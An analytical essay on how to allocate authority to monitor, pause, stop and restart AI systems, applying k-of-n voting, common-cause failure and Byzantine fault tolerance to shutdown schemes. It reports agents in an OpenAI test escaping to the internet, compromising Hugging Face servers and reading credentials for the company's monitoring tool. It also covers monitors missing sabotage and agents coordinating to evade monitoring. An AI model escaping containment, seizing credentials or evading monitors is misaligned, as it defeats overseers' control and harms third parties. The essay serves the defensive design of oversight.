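# Designing AI oversight and shutdown authority to survive compromised control points

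## What has to be stopped, who can stop it, and how control can fail

Shutdown authority over an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the power to halt it when it does harm or seems about to, and to keep it halted until someone decides to restart it. Oversight is monitoring the system so that the people with that power know when to use it. AI companies hold most of both today because they run their models on servers they own or rent. Governments hold some as well. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from all customers.

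Any person or thing that holds part of this power can fail. An engineer on duty may misjudge an alarm, and a regulator may grow too close to the firm it regulates. Passwords can leak, as some of OpenAI's did in July 2026 to AI agents the company was testing. A *control point* is any person, office, key, program or facility whose action or inaction can decide whether anyone watches, pauses or stops an AI system. A *holder* is anyone or anything with a vote or a key in a decision to pause, stop or restart an AI system. The design problem is to arrange the control points so that, even after some have failed, a dangerous system still stops and a harmless one keeps running.

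### Watching, pausing, shutting down, restarting

People often use "kill switch" to refer to several different powers. Monitoring is the power to see what a system does and raise an alarm. Pausing halts the system but keeps everything it needs to resume later. Shutting down ends the run or withdraws the system altogether. Restarting is a separate decision, often made by someone else. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their products, as Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026).

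Monitoring comes first, and it is still unreliable. Anthropic uses AI to look for sabotage by its own AI, and it tested this monitor on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the monitor caught 8 of the attacks in every trial, missed 20 in every trial, and caught the other 12 only some of the time. A holder of shutdown authority who acts only when such a monitor raises an alarm will miss some attacks.

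Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that staff must pause the training run or test if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour may therefore pass between detection and pause even when staff and tools meet these deadlines. OpenAI adopted the rule after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and after it had paused the training of new models for two weeks.

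That pause did not end all at once. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted the company as keeping its largest planned training run on hold while smaller ones went ahead to test the new safeguards. Washington also lifted its controls on Anthropic's models in stages. Whoever controls a restart can set conditions that nobody mentioned at the time of the stop. The Commerce Department first cleared one model, Mythos 5, for "certain trusted partners", according to a letter that Fortune (2026) cited in late June. It dropped the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

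### Many switches, many owners

An AI system has no equivalent of the single switch that can cut power to every machine in a factory, because it usually runs on many computers at once and acts through networks and accounts that belong to other people. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a set of "intervention levels", from the hardware up to the software through which a system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people with technical control of the switch there. The owner need not be the company that built the model.

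At every level, a shutdown can also be narrow or broad. An owner can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre at the level of physical infrastructure, and can block one address or cut the links between many on the network. Higher up, a developer can close a customer's access to the model or block the harness, the software that turns a model's output into actions. Commercial products already work at these higher levels. MuleSoft, a company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. According to Axios, the switch then blocks the credentials the agent needs. At the hardware level, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists kill switches in chips and limits on the connections between them.

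Which switch to use depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can end the misuse by closing the account. An agent that has escaped from a test without its developer noticing may have to be cut off at several levels, by owners who have never dealt with one another. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore want officials to establish, before they issue an order, where the incident comes from, the least disruptive way to end it, who owns that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, while doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible.

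*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three kinds of deployment by how far one organisation's control extends. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. The third is the open internet, where no central authority governs. An organisation has what the report calls "unilateral reach" over the whole system only in the first. In the other two, a firm's stop order halts its own agents, but the agents they interact with keep running.

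### Deciding and carrying out

The party entitled to order a shutdown may not control the switch, and the only switch available may cut off more people than the order covers. On 12 June 2026, the US government, citing national security, directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive did not order a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), but Anthropic cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called this the only way to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign nationals.

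The authority to order a shutdown can be spread among several people while the means of carrying it out stay with one, and the reverse is also possible. If five officials decide by majority vote whether to stop a system, but one engineer with one login carries out the decision, anyone who bribes the engineer or steals the login can override the officials. Conversely, if one minister can send a shutdown order to forty data centres, the means are spread across forty sites, but a single corrupt minister can still switch them all off.

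### Two ways to be wrong

A *missed stop* occurs when a system that should have stopped keeps running. The Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented case so far. In late May 2026 an internal OpenAI team saw an agent trading messages with others through a software repository, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using that repository to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the repository crashed, and this time investigators found that agents had taken it over. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company made the repairs on 5 and 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents got onto the internet through another flaw, and between 11 and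 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, running their own code on 41 servers.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It is less clear whether a stop on 27 June would have prevented the break-in, because the agents found another way out after the company paused and made repairs in early July. Resuming on 7 July seems at least as harmful as not stopping on 27 June.

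A *wrongful stop*, the opposite error, halts a system that should have kept running, whether by mistake or as an abuse. It can also cause physical harm. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation blacked out about 30 percent of San Francisco, and more than 1,500 of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at dark traffic lights or in traffic lanes. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026), stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire.

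Nobody had ordered those cars to stop. As the company explained in Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but now and then a car asks a human to confirm that it may proceed. The blackout set off so many requests at once that the answers came late. (Waymo's later decision to suspend service and park the fleet was a different matter, and probably a sound one, since it kept the cars out of the way of emergency crews.)

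It is not always clear which error has occurred. Anthropic regarded the June order as a misunderstanding. It had seen evidence only of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which yielded nothing that other public models could not do, and the government gave no details of its concern in its letter. Officials feared that users could get past the guardrails. Without more detail, an outsider cannot tell whether Washington stopped a safe system or a dangerous one. The harm was widespread in either case. CX Today's *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament, who complained that hospitals in Britain had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off.

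### How a control point fails

The least sinister failure is an outage, in which a holder or its equipment cannot act. Waymo's remote staff were honest and willing, but there were too few to cope that afternoon. The failure at OpenAI on 27 June was an honest error. The alarm worked and people investigated, but they drew the wrong conclusion.

*Capture* means that a holder comes to serve the party it should oversee, or another outside party, with or without a bribe. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", because a shutdown harms competitiveness and operations. A developer that holds the only switch to its own product is in this position from the start. *Collusion* means that two or more holders secretly coordinate against the purpose of the rule. These holders can include AI systems if a company uses them to watch other AI systems. Reid and colleagues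 count hidden coordination between agents to evade monitoring among the failures that worry safety researchers.

Control can also fail when an intruder takes it over and acts with the holder's own powers. An FBI warning (2022) described TRITON, malware that attackers aimed at an industrial safety system meant to start a safe shutdown in an emergency. Attackers designed the malware to make such systems stop operating or operate unsafely. With AI, the intruder may be the system under supervision. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents also got into the company's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

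A *common-cause failure* takes out several holders together because they share a supplier, an information source, an employer or a weakness. On 31 March 2026, for example, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the roads of Wuhan, and local police blamed a "system failure" (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Some passengers were trapped for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Separate cars can fail together when something they share breaks, and five overseers who all rely on one company's monitoring software may likewise provide little more protection than one.

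### Four designs

There are a few basic ways to assign the decision to stop the system. One central holder may decide alone, any one of several holders may have the power to stop it, or a *k-of-n rule* may require approval from *k* of the *n* holders, say three out of five. A k-of-n rule can be a *stop rule*, under which the system runs until *k* holders order a stop, or a *renewal rule*, under which it stops unless *k* holders keep renewing its permission to run. The table assumes that *k* is more than one and less than *n*, and that the central holder works under a stop rule.

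| Design | If every holder falls silent | What one corrupt holder can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| One central holder | The system keeps running | Force a wrongful stop, or let a dangerous system run |
| Any one of several may stop | The system keeps running | Force a wrongful stop |
| *k* of *n* must agree to stop | The system keeps running | Neither |
| *k* of *n* must keep renewing permission | The system stops | Neither |

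US offshore drilling regulations, published in the eCFR, let any worker halt a job that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal, and require the others to comply at once. One designated person on the facility decides when work resumes. The scheme accepts some wrongful stops because that person can investigate and reverse each one. It would suit an AI model with hundreds of millions of users less well, because one malicious or mistaken person with the authority to stop it could interrupt service for all of them.

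Under the renewal rule, a system stops unless its approval keeps being renewed. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could require a message from "the authorities" each minute and shut down without it. Blocking the messages would not help an attacker who wants to keep a dangerous system running, because that requires genuine approvals, but it would be enough to cause a wrongful stop. Waymo's cars had a mild version of this problem when a confirmation was slow to arrive. OpenAI is building a more limited version of the rule, in which infrastructure would terminate a test if staff do not respond soon after being paged. Since a missing response stops the test only after an alarm, staff do not have to keep renewing approval during normal operation.

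### The case for one holder and the case for several

The advantage of central authority is speed. The campaign group ControlAI argues in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a developer who notices a serious problem in a rival's system might need hours or days to find the right people and persuade them to shut it down. A government facing several companies at once would have to do the same with each. The Hugging Face incident only partly supports this argument. The agents compromised the platform about three days after they reached the internet, which was enough time for a committee to meet, but no one knew there was a problem.

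Clear responsibility seems to deserve more weight than speed in that case. One OpenAI team had seen the agents' messages in May and the on-call staff had seen them in June, yet in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the messages meant. This is close to a *coordination failure*, in which honest holders fail to act together in time. OpenAI responded by centralising, with a new protocol that will specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve their restoration. The offshore rules follow similar reasoning and require everybody on a facility to know at all times who is in charge.

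The case for shared authority is that anyone who captures, deceives or impersonates a sole holder can both keep a dangerous system running and switch off a safe one, with no other holder to object. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*, warned that chips with built-in switches would make users at home and abroad fear a unilateral shutdown by the US government. The order of June 2026 was carried out by letter and needed no special chip, but it was unilateral and lasted nearly three weeks. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it objected to the lack of a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. Requiring a second or third holder to agree is one way to force disclosure of the facts, because those holders will want to see them.

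Sharing a power among several holders slows its use, and it protects nobody if the holders all work for the same employer or trust the same faulty monitor. How much protection a system needs also depends on the power being protected. Mistakenly pausing an internal test for an hour does little harm, so a corrupt holder can do little with the power to order such a pause. The same holder could do much more harm with the power to restart a system that has already broken out of its test environment.

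## What probability theory says about how many holders should have to agree

Suppose *n* holders watch the same AI system under a *k*-of-*n* stop rule. In an emergency, each holder fails to vote for a stop with probability *m*. When nothing is wrong, each votes for a stop with probability *w*. If the holders err independently, meaning that one holder's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's, then *m*, *w*, *k* and *n* determine how often the group gets it wrong.

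A missed stop happens when fewer than *k* holders vote to stop during an emergency. For any particular set of *j* holders, the probability that they vote to stop and the other *n* − *j* do not is (1 − *m*)ʲ *m*ⁿ⁻ʲ. There are C(*n*, *j*) such sets, the number of ways to pick *j* people out of *n*. Adding up the cases from no votes to *k* − 1 votes gives the binomial formula:

P(missed stop) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − m)ʲ mⁿ⁻ʲ, for j = 0 to k − 1

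A wrongful stop takes at least *k* mistaken votes while the system is safe:

P(wrongful stop) = Σ C(n, j) wʲ (1 − w)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j = k to n

Suppose each holder misses a real emergency one time in ten (*m* = 0.10) and wrongly votes to stop one time in fifty (*w* = 0.02). Under a 2-of-3 rule, the group misses an emergency if at least two holders miss it. Exactly two can miss it in three ways, each with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, and all three miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the total probability is 0.028. The other figures are calculated the same way.

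| Votes needed to stop | Missed stop | Wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.001 | 0.059 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.028 | 0.0012 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.271 | 0.000008 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0086 | 0.00008 |

Letting any one of three holders stop the system almost eliminates missed stops but nearly triples wrongful ones. Requiring all three to agree has the opposite effect, and the group misses more than a quarter of emergencies. Requiring two of three to agree is the only three-holder rule that produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single holder.

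### Adding holders

Three of five does better still, and while the holders stay independent there is no limit to the improvement. Engineers established a result of this kind for relays, switches that open or close a circuit on an electrical signal. A bad relay may stay open when it should close, or close when it should stay open. Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, proved that anyone with enough bad relays can wire them into a circuit as reliable as they like, however bad the individual relays are. (Each relay does have to close more often when it gets the signal than when it does not. A million relays that ignore the signal are no better than one.)

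Their method was to replace one relay with a network of identical ones, as Drăgoi, Cowell and colleagues explain in *How Reliable are Compositions of Series and Parallel Networks Compared with Hammocks?*. For example, two pairs of relays can be wired so that current flows if both relays in either pair close. If a single relay fails to close 10 percent of the time and closes wrongly 2 percent of the time, the network of four fails to close 3.6 percent of the time and closes wrongly 0.08 percent of the time. Replacing each of the four relays with another such network lowers the rates to 0.5 percent and about one in a million.

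An organisation could copy the design with two offices of two officials each, where either office can stop an AI system if both its officials agree. Whether the system could be stopped would then depend on which officials were missing as well as how many. If both officials in one office are ill, the other office can still stop the system, but if one official in each office is ill, neither office can. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) makes the same point about machines, which can have very different life expectancies after the same number of failures.

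More holders do not always help. Birnbaum, Esary and Saunders (1961) extended Moore and Shannon's work to a much wider class of systems and found that, under mild assumptions, each design has a critical level of component reliability, above which the system is more reliable than a single component and below which it is less reliable. For a 2-of-3 vote the critical level is one half, and Anthropic's sabotage monitor caught fewer than half of the simulated attacks. Three independent monitors with a 40 percent detection rate would catch 35 percent of attacks if two of them had to agree, and 78 percent if one alarm were enough.

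Someone or something also has to count the votes. John von Neumann ran into this problem when he asked how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts. *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (Shannon, 1958) recounts that repeating a calculation and taking a majority vote was not enough, because the parts that took the vote were unreliable too. Von Neumann found ways around this, but they required many extra components. One method needed 60,000-fold redundancy to reduce a component's error rate from one in 200 operations to one in 10²⁰. According to Drăgoi and colleagues, Moore and Shannon's relays needed 100 to 1,000 times less redundancy, perhaps partly because the wiring of a relay network combines the switches without a separate counter.

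In a shutdown scheme, the counter may be a program that tallies votes or the one engineer with the login. If it fails to pass on 1 percent of valid stop orders, the missed-stop rate under a 1-of-3 rule rises from 0.1 percent to 1.1 percent, and adding holders cannot bring it below 1 percent. For a system that runs in one building, giving each holder a breaker on the same power line would remove the need for a counter, since any open breaker cuts the current.

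### Voting to stop and voting to continue

A system that needs *k* renewals out of *n* stops once *n* − *k* + 1 holders withhold theirs, because at most *k* − 1 renewals remain. With three holders, any one can stop a system that needs all three renewals, but all three must withhold theirs to stop a system that needs only one. Requiring two renewals is equivalent to requiring two votes to stop.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; journal version 1986) notes the same equivalence in economics. It compares two kinds of organisation that choose among projects. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a *polyarchy*, any one unit may take it up. Since every level of a hierarchy can block a project, a hierarchy of approvals is the same as a polyarchy of vetoes.

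The equivalence assumes that coordination takes no effort. Sah and Stiglitz observe that a firm in an ordinary polyarchy can turn down a project without telling anyone, whereas a unit with a veto has to inform the others when it uses it. Similarly, an order to stop an AI system has to reach every machine that runs it, whereas a holder can withhold a renewal by doing nothing.

A holder may fail to act by accident, because they are asleep or their connection is down. Their silence counts as a vote to keep the system running under a stop rule and as a vote to stop it under a renewal rule. Suppose each holder in the example is unreachable 5 percent of the time and otherwise errs at the same rates as before. With a 2-of-3 stop rule, the probability of a missed stop rises to 0.057, while that of a wrongful stop hardly changes, at 0.0011. With a 2-of-3 renewal rule, the probability of a missed stop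 is 0.025 and that of a wrongful stop is 0.014, about thirteen times as high as under the stop rule.

Those rates are per vote, and a renewal rule requires many votes. With daily renewal, a rate of 0.014 means about five wrongful stops a year if each day's errors are independent. With renewal every minute, the interval Nitzberg suggested for chips, it means about twenty a day. People could not vote that often, so machines would have to send the renewals until a holder told them to stop. A holder's silence would then keep the system running, as under a stop rule, but the system would still stop if the machines or their connections failed.

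### Which mistake costs more

The choice of *k* depends on how much loss each error causes and how often each could occur. Let *q* be the share of votes that take place in a real emergency, *A* the loss from a missed stop and *B* the loss from a wrongful one. The average loss per vote is then *qA* × P(missed stop) + (1 − *q*)*B* × P(wrongful stop). Dividing by *qA* gives P(missed stop) + *r* × P(wrongful stop), where *r* = (1 − *q*)*B* / *qA*. The best *k* minimizes this sum.

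In the three-holder example, requiring two votes instead of one raises the missed-stop rate by 0.027 and lowers the wrongful-stop rate by 0.058, which is worthwhile if *r* is above 0.47. Requiring three votes instead of two raises the missed-stop rate by 0.243 and lowers the wrongful-stop rate by only 0.0012, which is worthwhile only if *r* is above 207. Two of three is best between those values. If one vote in a hundred concerns a real emergency, this range includes every case in which a missed stop is between half and 211 times as harmful as a wrongful stop.

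The best *k* is lower when emergencies are more harmful and higher when they are rarer. If one vote in 10,000 concerned a real emergency, letting any one holder stop the system would make sense only if a missed stop did at least about 21,000 times as much harm as a wrongful one. Nobody can estimate either number well for a catastrophe that has never happened. This favors an intermediate rule, because requiring two of three holders to agree stays best while *r* varies by a factor of more than 400.

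Sah and Stiglitz (1988) showed in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* that when members are equally prone to both errors, a simple majority is best if *r* is one, and for other values of *r* the best rule moves closer to a majority as the committee grows or its members' judgment improves. They also showed that a larger committee should require more votes, but the increase should be smaller than the number of members added.

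A majority is still a poor default when one kind of error is much worse than the other. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 language models accept or reject items such as computer programs and factual claims, and compared several ways of choosing *k*. Choosing *k* based on how bad each kind of error was reduced the committees' losses by 16 percent relative to majority voting. A method that wrongly assumed independent errors still achieved about four-fifths of that reduction.

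Designers can sometimes change *m* and *w* as well. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), one advantage of machines in group decisions is that people can specify how the machines should err. A sensitive monitor that raises many false alarms would suit a rule that needs several votes, and a monitor that rarely raises false alarms would suit a rule under which one alarm is enough.

Restarting needs its own calculation, because mistakenly approving a restart lets a dangerous system run. If all three holders must approve a restart, and they misjudge danger at the rates in the example, they allow a dangerous restart with probability 0.001 and refuse a safe one with probability 0.059. That may be a good trade-off after a serious incident. But requiring unanimity also lengthens some wrongful stops, which raises *B* and therefore the number of votes a stop should need.

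### When holders fail together

The binomial formula assumes that errors are independent. Designers of nuclear power plants made the same assumption about backup safety equipment. A report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded from operating experience and risk studies that the assumption was not valid. Another NRC report found that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems.

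Suppose the 0.10 chance of missing an emergency has two parts. With probability 0.01, a shared failure, such as a broken monitoring feed, makes all the holders miss it. Otherwise, each holder misses it independently with probability 0.09. Under a 1-of-3 rule, the missed-stop rate is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.09³, or 0.0107, roughly ten times the earlier figure. Under a 2-of-3 rule, it rises only from 0.028 to about 0.033, because two separate mistakes were already fairly common.

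Unanimity loses its protection against wrongful stops in the same way. If a tenth of each holder's 0.02 chance of a mistaken vote comes from a false alarm that fools all three, the wrongful-stop rate under a 3-of-3 rule rises from 0.000008 to 0.002. The rules at the two extremes depend most on holders not making the same mistake at once, so a shared cause of error weakens them most.

Ten independent holders, any one of whom could stop the system, would miss one emergency in ten billion. With the shared failure, they would miss one in a hundred, only slightly fewer than three holders would, because none of them can see an emergency when the feed is down. Halving the probability of the shared failure to 0.005 would prevent more misses than adding any number of holders.

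Reliability engineers call the shared fraction of failures, one-tenth in this example, the beta factor. Rausand and Lundteigen cover a model based on it in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The shared fraction must be large for Anthropic's monitor, since half the simulated attacks got past all ten runs. More runs of the same monitor would probably not have found many of those attacks. NRC analysts identify groups of components that are likely to fail together by looking for a common purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A similar list for AI overseers might include the company that built the monitor and the employer that pays the staff.

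Shared failure is often partial, because some emergencies are harder to spot than others and every holder does worse on the hard ones. Li and Hai model this with a common factor that pushes all committee members' judgments the same way, giving those judgments a correlation *ρ*. As the committee grows, the error rate of a majority vote approaches Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*), where *p* is each member's accuracy and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each member is right 90 percent of the time, even a very large committee errs about 0.2 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.2, and 3.5 percent at a correlation of 0.5. The correlations that Li and Hai could measure among AI models from different families averaged nearly 0.6.

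Li and Hai show that unanimous approval may be weaker evidence than a divided vote if members' errors are more strongly correlated in bad cases than in good ones. Five renewals out of five could mean that the system is safe, or that all five holders are reading the same broken monitor.

### Behaviour, delay and attack

The error rates in the formula are fixed, but people adjust to the rule they work under. Sah and Stiglitz found that units set a stricter standard for approval in a polyarchy, where one unit's approval is final, than in a hierarchy, where someone else will check. A holder who can stop an AI system alone will probably want more evidence than one who needs two others to agree. The real gap between a 1-of-3 rule and a 3-of-3 rule may therefore be smaller than in the table.

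The formula also leaves out time. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a committee whose members all judge at once has the shortest delay, and a hierarchy whose levels judge in turn has the longest. When three holders check an alarm one after another, the first will reject a false alarm 98 percent of the time, so the other two usually don't have to check it. In a real emergency, however, all three have to finish before anything stops.

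The basic model also limits each holder to a yes-or-no vote, with no discussion. Discussion might correct some mistakes, but it might also spread one person's mistake to the rest, and it takes time. If each of five holders needs three minutes to explain what they see, a joint call takes 15 minutes, while separate conversations between every pair, held one after another, take an hour. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false. A correct vote that arrives too late has the same effect as a missed emergency, so adding holders can increase *m*.

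The formula also assumes that mistakes are accidental. Suppose one of three holders works for an attacker and always votes the wrong way. Under a 3-of-3 rule, that holder can block every stop. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the corrupt holder cannot decide alone, but missed stops rise from 0.028 to 0.19 because both honest holders now have to recognise the emergency. Wrongful stops rise from 0.0012 to 0.04 because one honest mistake is now enough. Both rates are about twice those of a single honest holder. The attacker can also wait until one honest holder is away, when the other cannot stop the system.

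## What Byzantine agreement and quorum theory require of a shared stop decision

A corrupt holder who always votes the wrong way does limited harm, because everybody counts the same vote, but one who tells one colleague "stop" and another "keep running" can do more. Computer scientists call a participant *Byzantine* if it may behave in any way, including lying, staying silent or telling different parties different things. They write *f* for the largest number of Byzantine participants a design has to survive. Unlike *m* and *w*, the error rates of the previous section, *f* involves no probabilities. A design for *f* = 2 has to work whichever two holders the attacker controls and however well they coordinate. The theory does not determine how large *f* should be, which depends on how easily an attacker could bribe or hack the holders.

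### One traitor among three

In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) studied a group of computers, some of them faulty, that had to agree on a clock time or sensor reading by exchanging messages. They proved that a group of three cannot reliably agree if one is faulty, although engineers had generally assumed it could. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) retold the problem as a story. A commanding general sends an order to several lieutenants, and anyone, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

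Suppose a safety officer can order the managers of two data centres, one in the east and one in the west, to stop a model that runs in both. One of the three is corrupt. The east manager hears "stop" from the officer, then hears from the west manager that the officer said to keep running. The east manager can't tell whether the west manager is lying or the officer gave two different orders. If the west manager is lying, the officer is honest and the east manager has to obey. The other case looks the same to the east manager, who therefore has to obey there too.

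By the same reasoning, the west manager has to follow whatever the officer says. A corrupt officer can therefore tell the west manager to continue and the other manager to stop, and the model keeps running in the west. Pease and colleagues proved that three parties cannot solve the problem even with unlimited rounds of messages.

Adding a third manager solves this problem. The officer sends an order to all three, each manager tells the other two what they heard, and each then follows the majority of the three reports. If one manager is corrupt, each honest manager still has two true reports out of three. If the officer is the corrupt one, all three managers are honest and have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision.

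The limit for larger groups follows from the limit for three. If six people could survive two traitors, three people could survive one, because each of the three could play the parts of two of the six and a single traitor would control only two parts. Since three people cannot survive one traitor, six cannot survive two, and it takes at least seven. In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to survive *f* traitors. Lamport and colleagues showed that the same limit applies under a looser standard of agreement, where the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

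### What signatures change

The argument about the two data centres assumes that the west manager can misquote the officer. If the officer signs each order with a signature that nobody can forge, a manager who claims to have received a different order has to show it. Two contradictory orders with the officer's signature prove that the officer is corrupt, and both managers then follow a default they agreed on beforehand. With signatures, Lamport and colleagues' method works for any number of traitors if the recipients countersign the orders and pass them on for *f* + 1 rounds. Their generals retreat by default. The holders of an AI system would have to choose whether the default is to stop or to carry on, which is also the choice between a renewal rule and a stop rule.

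A signature only shows that someone used the key. If a holder's signing key had been among the secrets that OpenAI's agents could read in July 2026, the agents could have voted in that holder's name. A holder whose key is exposed in this way counts as Byzantine in the theory, even if the holder is honest.

Signatures also cannot prevent a faulty party from withholding a message. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) points out that a faulty server cannot alter a signed certificate without detection but can hide that its issuer has revoked it. A corrupt data-centre operator could likewise keep showing a signed permission to run a model and suppress the message that withdrew it.

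### Waiting for holders who may never answer

The generals' methods assume that a recipient can tell when a message is missing. In practice, nobody can tell a holder who will never answer from one who is slow. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that if messages can take any length of time and even one member may drop out without warning, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the group reaches a decision. This is true even if nobody lies and every message eventually arrives.

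Suppose seven holders will stop a system if all of them begin in favour, and let it run if all begin against. If we change their starting opinions one at a time, from all against to all in favour, at some point changing a single holder's opinion seems to change the outcome. But if that holder drops out before sending any messages, the other six see the same messages whichever opinion the missing holder had, so they must reach the same decision either way. In at least one of the two cases, then, the starting opinions did not settle the outcome, which depended on whose messages came late.

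Fischer and colleagues showed that from any undecided position of this kind, a suitable delay leads to another undecided position, and this can continue indefinitely. An attacker who can slow down messages may therefore be able to block a decision without corrupting any participant. They did not conclude that agreement is hopeless in practice. Designers can make more realistic assumptions about timing or accept a method that reaches a decision with probability one.

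*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) gets around the problem by separating two guarantees. *Safety* means the group never does anything wrong, and *liveness* means it eventually does what it should. The paper's method, PBFT, keeps the group safe however late messages arrive. Liveness does depend on timing, but it requires only that message delays do not keep growing too fast forever.

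In PBFT, one computer, the primary, proposes the next operation and gives it a number. The others send one another the proposal they received under that number. A computer that can show the same proposal from 2*f* + 1 members announces that it is ready to commit, and it acts once it has 2*f* + 1 such announcements. This last step ensures that enough honest computers have a record of the decision if the group has to replace the primary. When the primary seems to have failed, the others move on to the next one. If it was only slow, the switch takes some time but does not lead to conflicting decisions. Castro and Liskov used this method to build a file server that ran only 3 percent slower than a standard one.

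When holders vote on whether to stop an AI system, a wrongful stop is a safety failure in this technical sense and a missed stop is a liveness failure, although most people would call the missed stop the safety failure. When holders vote on permission to run or restart, letting a dangerous system run violates safety, and keeping a harmless one switched off violates liveness. When the network is unreliable, a group that uses PBFT waits, so the AI system keeps running if stopping it requires a vote and eventually halts if running it requires renewed permission.

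A group can save time by expelling members who answer slowly, as two systems before PBFT did, but Castro and Liskov warn that an attacker can then delay honest members until the rest expel them. Delaying members is generally easier than taking control of them. A shutdown scheme that removed unreachable holders would have the same weakness. Someone who controlled two of seven holders could jam the phones of three others and would then have two of the four remaining votes.

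### Why quorums have to overlap

Silence is also why PBFT needs 3*f* + 1 members even though they sign their messages. A *quorum* is a set of holders whose agreement is enough for a decision. If two of seven holders may never answer, the group cannot require more than five votes, so let any five form a quorum. Two quorums of five drawn from seven holders share at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 members. At most two of those three are Byzantine, so at least one honest holder belongs to both quorums. That holder will not sign two contradictory orders, so two such orders cannot both collect five signatures.

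With only six holders, the group could wait for at most four. Two quorums of four may share just two members, and if both are Byzantine, they could sign one order with two honest colleagues and the opposite order with the other two. In general, two quorums of *n* − *f* members share at least *n* − 2*f*. This overlap must exceed *f*, which again gives *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

### A stop needs less agreement than that

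Overlap between quorums matters when a group might issue two contradictory orders, but a plain order to stop has no other order to contradict it. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) analyses groups of monitors that must approve an AI agent's action, such as a payment, before it goes ahead. The same reasoning applies to a shutdown if stopping is the action that needs approval.

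Suppose every honest holder can check the relevant facts, votes are signed, and anyone who receives a vote can forward it. A stop should then require at least *f* + 1 votes, so that the Byzantine holders cannot trigger one alone, and at most *n* − *f*, so that the honest holders can trigger one without them. With seven holders and *f* = 2, any threshold from three to five works. A workable threshold exists whenever *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1, so five holders would be enough to tolerate two Byzantine ones.

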